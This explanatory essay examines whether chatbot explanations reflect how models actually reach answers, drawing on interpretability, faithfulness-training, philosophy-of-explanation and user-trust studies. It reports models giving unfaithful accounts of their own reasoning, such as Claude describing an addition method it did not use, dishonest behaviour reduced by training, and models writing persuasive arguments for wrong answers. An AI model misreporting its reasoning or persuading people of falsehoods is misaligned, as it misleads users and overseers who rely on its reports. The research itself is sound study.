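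J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying a layer's vector by J_ℓ and applying the network's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High scores mark the tokens that the vector would tend to make the model write at some point, on average across many contexts. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and call the patterns it finds the *J-space*.

When researchers asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". The patterns also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", and swapping this for "ant" changed the answer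 from 8 to 6.

The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. To measure its role in reports, Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. The part inside the J-space moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

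The method itself partly produces this contrast, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on words. An experiment with a Spanish passage gives more independent evidence. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so its report did not reflect the information it used to continue the text.

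The same could happen with the leave answer. If the network chose "five" over "ten" through routine processing outside the J-space, it would have little direct access to that choice when explaining it later and would have to reconstruct a reason from the text. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test answers based on retrieved documents, so this is only a possibility. The lens is also approximate and finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

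In an invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues suggest that Claude's account of its addition reflects the same split, though they consider this insufficiently documented. They compare Claude to people, who can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well but often invent explanations for the rest of their thinking. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

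### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers could train models to give better explanations, but nobody can supply correct examples to imitate, because a correct explanation depends on how the particular model behaves. Researchers have therefore derived the training signal from how the model's output changes when its input is changed.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used one-word explanations. For a message such as "I hate waking up early", they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the model's own prediction fell:

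influence of word w = p(prediction | full text) − p(prediction | text without w)

Two Tulu-2 models were trained on 50,000 examples in which the word with the largest influence on the prediction was treated as the correct explanation. Depending on the version, the model had to name the word, blank it out, or rewrite the sentence so that the prediction would change. An explanation passed if making the corresponding edit changed the prediction.

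When the larger model judged whether messages were positive or negative, its pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking it out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for rewriting. These results are better than they look, because most messages don't depend on a single word. When Doi and colleagues tried every word, the best one changed the prediction in only 30.4% of a sample of messages. Training the models on correct answers to the task, without explanations, brought little or no improvement.

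The benefit carried over to new tasks reliably only for explanations that named words. After training on sentiment, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points on sorting news stories by topic. Training in one style of explanation often helped with the others. Doi and colleagues found that the model named words like "hate" for sentiment and "Iraq" for news, so it hadn't just learned a fixed list. But any reader might pick the same words, so a comparison with another model's choices, like the one Mayne and colleagues made, would help show whether the training improved self-knowledge.

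In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on explanations written in ordinary sentences. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers add the word "secretly" and check whether the answer changes. The explanation is rewarded if it mentions "secretly" and the word changed the answer, or if it omits "secretly" and the answer stayed the same. The model therefore can't get more reward by mentioning everything than by mentioning nothing.

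One study trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on prompts with inserted text, either random words or a stated opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. It measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. This correlation was low before training. After training, it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with random words, and 0.664 and 0.607 with opinions. If half the insertions are influential and the errors are evenly split, a correlation of 0.664 means that explanations mention influential insertions and omit the others about 83% of the time.

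The figures for opinions may be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same pair for a different test and one pair may be a copying error. In that test, the models only had to answer yes or no to whether the insertion had changed their decision. The other training, by imitation, did not lead the models to disclose what they had detected when asked for an explanation, and they often wrote something generic.

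The improvement from rewards carried over to questions from other datasets, with correlations of up to 0.691, but hardly to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained on random words, reached 0.178 on opinions, but training on opinions didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A company that trains its chatbot to report when it followed a user's guess therefore can't assume the chatbot will also report favouring the first passage in the prompt.

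Cheah and colleagues also note that they labeled which insertions were influential before training and didn't update the labels as the model changed. Some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives readers less context.

Other researchers directly reward explanations that help predict a model's answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, have a model write several chains of thought for one input and score each by how well it helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed input. They then train the first model to prefer the high-scoring chains, and use a language model to rewrite some low-scoring ones as more good examples. *Self-CTRL* scores explanations in a similar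 way.

A model's behaviour can also change to match its explanations. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, even in tasks that nobody interrupted. If a chatbot's explanations describe a sensible policy, one that learns to follow them would be at least as useful to the employee as one that accurately describes what it already does.

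Training has been less successful on open-ended prompts. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from trained models helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would have changed the models' behaviour, and many were wrong.

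## What is missing when no theory stands behind an explanation?

GPT-5.2 explained its choice in the vehicle dilemma with a general principle, and then broke that principle when the victims' genders changed. A theory is a general account from which many particular answers follow, so people who know it can apply it to new cases and see whether it holds. Three kinds of theory could stand behind an explanation of the leave answer:

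- A theory of the subject would show why the claim is true. Here it consists of the company's rules and how they fit together, including which staff section 7 leaves out.
- A theory of likeness would define what makes two texts similar, in which respects and with what weights.
- A theory of the computation would describe how the network turns a prompt into an answer, in terms general enough to predict its other answers.

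The personnel department knows most of the theory of the subject. But no engineer wrote a theory of similarity into the embedding model, and researchers have only pieces of a theory of the computation, such as attribution graphs for single prompts.

### What MYCIN could show

Some older programs could display a readable account of their own computation. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, worked by applying hundreds of if-then rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times, and each time MYCIN goes one step further up its chain of goals:

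1. The answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed (rule 343).
2. That will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids (rule 395).
3. That will help determine which organism is causing the infection. If the patient has bacterial meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (rule 543).

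This explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because MYCIN printed the rules it was applying. The display began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the developer Edward Shortliffe added a command that showed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and his colleagues realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

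Clancey discovered how much the display left out when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Rule 543 links steroids to certain bacteria but omits the reason. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. Another rule prohibits prescribing tetracycline to children under eight but omits that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A student who knows only the rule can't judge when an exception would be reasonable.

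The rules also couldn't explain the order of the questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because rule 535 comes before rule 543. Even the 0.4 for *E. coli* was hard to interpret because, like a cosine, it combined several things in one figure. The numbers in such rules generally reflected both how likely a cause was and how important it was not to overlook it.

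MYCIN could therefore show the rules it had applied, but it contained almost no medical theory. A chatbot is nearly the opposite. If a doctor asks one why young children shouldn't take tetracycline, it will probably describe the effect on teeth and bones, because medical textbooks do. But it can't print the rule it applied, because its parameters contain no list of rules. A MYCIN developer who disagreed with rule 543 could edit it and know which later consultations the edit would affect. Nobody can correct a chatbot's explanation this way.

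Human experts don't always have a theory ready either. Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't used them to reach their decisions. Ten years later, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) described justifications for rules as "post-hoc design rationales". They help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove it correct.

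### Alike in what respect?

MYCIN matched facts against rules, whereas a retriever ranks passages by how similar they are to the question. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that calling two things similar tells us little until we say in what respect. The newsletter is on the same topic as the handbook rule, while the clause on fixed-term contracts is binding on staff, as the rule is. Which is more similar to the rule depends on whether topic or legal force matters more.

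Counting shared properties doesn't settle the question because, as Goodman pointed out, every two things have the same number of properties in common if belonging to any possible group counts as a property. The four chunks in the leave example can form 2⁴ = 16 groups, including the empty one. Any two chunks appear together in 2² = 4 of them, so the parking notice shares as many properties with the handbook rule as the fixed-term clause does. To get a different result, someone has to decide which properties matter more, and that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

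Quine (1969) asked why people expect the next emerald they find to be green, and wrote of "the dubious scientific standing of a general notion of similarity". People rely on similarity to form expectations long before they can say what it consists of.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory of how people judge likeness. In the contrast model of Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, each object is a set of features, and the similarity of a to b is

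S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and the weights θ, α and β are zero or positive. Suppose the leave question has two features (annual leave, carrying over) and the handbook rule has the same two plus "five days" and "31 March". If each feature counts 1, with θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.25, then

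- the similarity of the question to the rule is 2 − 0 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5;
- the similarity of the rule to the question is 2 − 2 − 0 = 0.

Subtracting one direction from the other gives the general condition for this asymmetry:

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

Similarity is the same in both directions only if α equals β or the two objects have equally prominent features of their own. According to Tversky, people often judge the less prominent object to be more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. For example, they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, and they find an ellipse more like a circle than a circle like an ellipse.

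Cosine similarity can't reproduce this asymmetry, because u·v always equals v·u. It also limits how dissimilar two things can be when both are similar to a third. Tversky borrows an example from William James in which Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose an embedding model gives each of the first two pairs a cosine of 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. The angle between Jamaica and Russia can then be at most about 52 degrees, so their cosine must be at least 0.62. A single score per pair can't show that the first similarity is geographic and the second political. Tversky treats the example as a reason to doubt geometric models, not as a refutation of them.

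The contrast model is not a complete theory of likeness either. It describes how people judge likeness, not how they should. Someone also has to choose the features before the formula can produce a number, and Tversky acknowledges that any test of the model is partly a test of that choice. But people can discuss which features matter. If a colleague argues that the newsletter is relevant because it is about carrying over leave, the employee can reply that it applied only to 2022. She can't dispute a cosine of 0.80 in this way, because contrastive training set the weights from pairs of texts without specifying in what respect the texts were alike.

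This is a reason not to accept "this passage was the most similar" as a justification for relying on the passage. Search can still use cosines, because a retriever is meant to find useful passages rather than imitate human judgement.

### What a "because" has to do

Philosophers of science have tried to say what makes a statement an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the most influential statement of the *deductive-nomological* model, which requires an explanation to be a valid argument with at least one general law among its premises. The leave answer fits this pattern, although a company rule is not a law of nature:

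1. All staff on permanent contracts may carry over up to five days.
2. This employee is on a permanent contract.
3. Therefore, this employee may carry over up to five days.

If the chatbot writes "because section 7 allows five days", it states the first premise and omits the second. The second premise is easy to supply, but it is the one that is false for staff on fixed-term contracts.

The same sentence doesn't fit the pattern as an account of why the model wrote "five", because nobody knows a law from which that output follows. The parameters and the prompt determine the probability of "five", so a deduction exists in principle. But it consists of billions of multiplications, and no one has found a general statement in it that is much shorter than the network itself.

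A deduction can also run in the wrong direction. One can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Cases like this led many philosophers to causal accounts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers those developed since about 1990. In James Woodward's *interventionist* account, X helps explain Y if changing X, without disturbing Y in any other way, would change Y. Making the pole taller lengthens the shadow, but changing the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height.

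A chatbot's "because" can meet this standard. If an engineer changes section 7 to three days and the model then writes "three", section 7 helps explain the answer. Abbas and colleagues ran essentially this test when they changed dates in the passages. The test requires no theory of the network, but someone has to run it, and the wording of the explanation can't replace it.

One successful test also leaves open how far the relationship extends. The model's answer may follow section 7 when the limit is three days but not when it is sixty. On Woodward's account, an explanation is deeper if it holds over a wider range of changes. Without a theory of the computation that would give this range in advance, engineers have to find it by trying many cases.

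### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model that predicts well over a wide range may not have learned the theory behind its data. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers other phenomena. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a Transformer makes the same step from prediction to theory.

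Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. The network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that repeats the last position.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. The researchers retrained the network to predict this force. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples produced five different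 formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so the network might not have been able to infer the planets' masses. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem. In the first test, they scaled the forces within each orbit so that mass made no difference. In the second, they included two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. A network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses also failed to recover the law.

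Symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of numbers, so the strange formulas shouldn't be read as laws the network had learned. Getting five unrelated formulas mainly indicates that the predictions followed no simple law.

The failure also doesn't extend to every Transformer. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces it to missing *inductive biases*, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as separate tokens, so the network had no built-in information about which bins were close together in space. Transformers given simple preferences for smoothness in space and for the recent past did learn a Newtonian model. Which model a network learned depended on how much of the past it had access to. This makes sense because a network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it,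 while one given only the last few positions has to work out how the planet is accelerating. Two networks can therefore both predict orbits well even if only one uses anything like Newton's law, and their predicted positions may not show which one does.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence that networks do build structured models comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small Transformer trained only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

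To find out whether the Transformer kept track of the board, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to read the contents of each square from the Transformer's internal vectors. The probe succeeded, but information can be present without having any effect. The researchers therefore altered the vectors to match a board with a changed square, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes it to confirm that the internal board has a causal role.

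At first only a complicated probe could read the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With these categories, a linear formula can read the board, and adding or subtracting vectors is enough to control the model's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same kind of representation even in a network with a single layer. Researchers who looked only for black and white would have missed this structure, and people who explain a network in human terms can likewise miss the categories it uses.

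Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, retrained their networks on 100 examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two orders of play that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), a Transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708. The trained networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When reconstructing the board, one of them often got squares wrong but still produced a board that allowed the correct set of moves.

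But the team's other results show that training on moves did teach the Transformer something reusable about the board. On a new task, judging which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. This doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, who conclude only that the board is not the models' inductive bias on new tasks, meaning the pattern they favour when they have few examples.

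The two lines of research are compatible if the network keeps as much of the board as it needs to find legal moves and uses it for that purpose, but does not base every new task on it. The interventions show what the network uses to predict moves, while the retraining shows how it generalises from a few examples of a different task. Similarly, a leave chatbot might represent the difference between permanent and fixed-term staff and use it to answer a direct question about contracts, but ignore it when someone asks how many days of leave they can carry over.

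### Can an opaque model still help people understand?

Perhaps the user doesn't need a theory of the computation. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main limit on the understanding people gain from a network is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She thinks that not knowing how the network works matters much less.

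Her argument starts from a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin requires more than 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. The details of the implementation, such as whether a person moves the coins by hand or a computer simulates them, are irrelevant. The model shows how segregation could arise, but researchers needed evidence that people actually move for such reasons to show that real cities became segregated this way. They obtained some only years later.

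Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence for the link | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| Predicts diseases from medical records | Partial: some predictions seem to depend on which tests doctors ordered | Which patterns deserve further research |
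| Infers sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak: many of its cues are grooming and styles of photograph | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Since the opacity is the same in all three, she concludes that it can't account for the differences in understanding.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't show that knowing the inside of the network is unimportant, because the inside is opaque in the same way in every case. Other philosophers argue that people often need to know what a network relies on before they can judge the link at all. For example, researchers found that a program trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Such patients had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. The program's predictions were accurate for the records, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to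 send home would have endangered those patients.

These critics also reject the comparison with Schelling's coins, because people can state the rule that moves the coins but not the function that a large network computes. They conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for explanation, and that networks mostly provide a weaker kind of understanding, such as new correlations to investigate.

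The two sides are closer than they appear. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan herself accepts that people need more transparency about how a model reaches its conclusions when errors would do more harm. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Jensen responds to the analogy between machine-learning models and simplified models like Schelling's by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. Kepler's ellipses, for example, were useful before Newton, but they couldn't show how hard the sun pulls on the Earth.

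Sullivan's view is largely right for the employee, who can check the answer against section 7 and the contract terms. But each check covers only one claim. The skin-cancer network does a single task, and its developers could test it on thousands of moles. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so good evidence that its answers on leave are correct does little to show that its answers on tax are too.

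### Stating a theory without using it

Chatbots learn from text that contains theories, so they can state a correct theory that played no part in their answer. Claude did this when it explained its addition by describing the method taught in school. MYCIN couldn't make this mistake because it could display only the rules it had.

A small test by Vafa and colleagues shows how much stating a theory can differ from using it. They gave three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 points in its orbit. For ten of these points, the prompt also included the size of the gravitational force, labelled only as an "outcome", and the models had to predict it for the rest. Most of their predictions were poor.

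Newton's law makes the task easy. For a single planet the masses don't change, so the force times the squared distance, r², is constant. In the researchers' example, an early position is (−26.06, −7.01), so r² is about 728. The outcome, which is the force, is about 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ there, which makes the constant about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so the outcome should be about 0.0212/657 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The other 439 missing values take one division each.

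Any of the three models could have written out Newton's law on request, but that would have been poor evidence that a model had used it to fill in the numbers. The prompt described them as physics experts and the planet as orbiting the sun, but it didn't identify the outcomes as forces, so the test measured whether they would recognise that the law applied. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and more recent models may well do better.

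The leave example can have the same gap. Suppose the chatbot explains that companies limit carry-over so that staff take enough rest and holiday owed to them doesn't build up in the accounts. This is a sensible theory of why such rules exist, and the employee can check it with the personnel department. But it would fit an answer of three, five or ten days equally well, so it gives her no reason to prefer the number she received.

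## How do explanations change what users believe?

An explanation may make the employee more confident that she can carry over five days, even if it gives her no good reason to be. Researchers have tested such effects by showing people a model's answers with different explanations, or with none, and then measuring what they believe.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence with its readers' confidence. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right, which users normally don't see. The readers' confidence is the probability they give that the answer is right after reading the model's explanation. Each of 301 participants judged 40 answers. Some judged answers to exam questions from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others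 judged answers to trivia questions from a version of GPT-4o.

The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' probabilities but only 59% to 60% for readers' confidence. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations didn't convey.

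Readers also overrated the models on the exam questions. For GPT-3.5, the gap between readers' confidence in a group of answers and the share that were right averaged about 29 percentage points. The gap was the same for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered their confidence.

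When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which the explanation's wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, participants' confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. This didn't help them answer the exam questions, because most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

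### Explanations and sources have different effects

People may feel confident and still decide well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured decisions by giving 308 people eight factual questions, each with a reply from an invented chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew the answers. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

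| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When answers had neither, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions with surprising answers.

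Kim and colleagues warn that explanations lead people to rely on wrong answers, but the same figures show a larger benefit when the answer is right. If a chatbot is right with probability p, the percentage of people who end up with the right answer is

answer only: 67.2p + 21.8(1 − p)

with explanation: 78.2p + 17.2(1 − p)

Explanations would increase the share of correct decisions whenever the chatbot is right more than about 29% of the time. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would raise that share from about 63% to 72%. This calculation assumes that people would agree with a better chatbot at the same rates. It also counts all errors equally, although wrongly trusting an answer can do more harm than wrongly doubting one. An employee who loses five days of leave because she believed the chatbot is worse off than one who calls the personnel department unnecessarily.

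The benefit of sources is harder to interpret, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when people had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's citations.

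Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred in only three of the 12 questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

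### Arguments for wrong answers

Other experiments have asked models to argue for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), paid raters scored the second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions from 1 to 5, before and after reading an argument for them. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's arguments, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. The averages before reading should have been about equal, since nobody had yet seen an argument, but they differed by up to 0.78, which is more than any model's arguments raised them. The figures therefore can't show which model is the most persuasive.

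Arguing for an answer can also make people believe it less. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against right and wrong answers to 100 commonsense questions. People gave 3,000 ratings of how likely the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), which the researchers compared with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.46 points but lowered those of right answers by about 0.35. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering ratings by more than a point.

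The largest of these studies is *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), in which 205 participants rated how much they trusted 40 answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had persuasive ones. In about 65% of cases, participants gave the explanation as the main basis for their rating. In those cases their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

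In the experiment, people who judged by the explanation could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, while people with relevant knowledge did better. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers account for readers' expertise when measuring how convincing an explanation is. For example, a doctor may notice an invented detail that impresses a patient. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust the explanations added.

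In all these studies, the researchers instructed a model to defend a given answer, which differs somewhat from a chatbot giving a wrong answer by accident and explaining it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, who found that deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones. Unintentionally misleading explanations may be less convincing.

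### Does it help to read both sides?

If arguments for an answer sway people too much, a chatbot could also give the arguments against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using high-school graduates and problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of the problems incorrectly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

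| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for seeing how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

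Reading both sides of the argument made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The table only weakly supports the abstract's claim that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The chain of thought increased acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points. All four kinds of explanation improved overall accuracy, from 53.8% with no explanation to between 56.2% and 60.4%. The groups were small, so the advantage of reading both sides needs to be tested in a larger study.

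Palta and colleagues also showed some people both arguments, but the result was less encouraging. People rated right answers about 1.85 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, and only about 1.2 points higher with both, mostly because ratings of right answers fell. The two studies used very different questions. People already know that a dropped glass is likely to break, so an argument against it can only confuse them. When they can't solve an exam problem, they have little knowledge for an argument to undermine, and a good objection may give them their first useful information. Asking a chatbot for the case against its answer is therefore more promising for a question about leave rules than for one about everyday life.

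A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), also found that explanations help. In it, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much to trust someone or something. The model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, and greater confidence is not a problem when accuracy also improves.

### Following an explanation and understanding it

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then tried to write out, step by step, how each device works, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanations exposed gaps they hadn't noticed.

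People seldom have to produce such an explanation, so they can mistake familiarity for understanding. A chatbot's fluent explanation makes this mistake easier, because the user can follow each sentence without working out any of the steps. The employee reads that section 7 allows five days and that the newsletter covered only 2022, and feels she now understands the leave rules. If she tried to write them down for a new colleague, she might notice that she doesn't know whom section 7 covers.

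None of the experiments above tests this illusion directly, since none asked people to rate their understanding before and after writing the explanation themselves, but some of the results fit it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wanted to ask a follow-up question about 71% of Theta's right answers and 65% of its wrong ones when the answers came without an explanation or sources. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. People were as satisfied with explanations of wrong answers as with those of right ones.

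Users can also overestimate how well they understand the chatbot itself. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study found the one-sided argument most helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written it afterwards with no access to DeepSeek-R1's computation. They found the chain of thought, which DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering, the least helpful, possibly in part because a raw chain of thought is hard to read.

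In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached the answer, often because the replies went step by step or included sources. Three people, all of whom knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

### Checks that users can make themselves

A user with no access to the model can still test an answer. Suppose the chatbot told the employee that she may carry over five days because she has a permanent contract. The table shows what four checks would establish.

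| Check | One result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the rule in the current handbook and contract terms | They allow her five days: the claim is true, however the model produced it | They allow a different number: the claim is false, even if the explanation was faithful |
| Repeat the question in a new conversation | Same answer: the answer is fairly stable, but may be wrong every time | Different answer: at least one of the two is wrong |
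| Change "permanent" to "fixed-term" and ask again | Answer changes: the contract type probably affects the answer | Answer stays the same: the explanation would mislead a colleague on a fixed-term contract |
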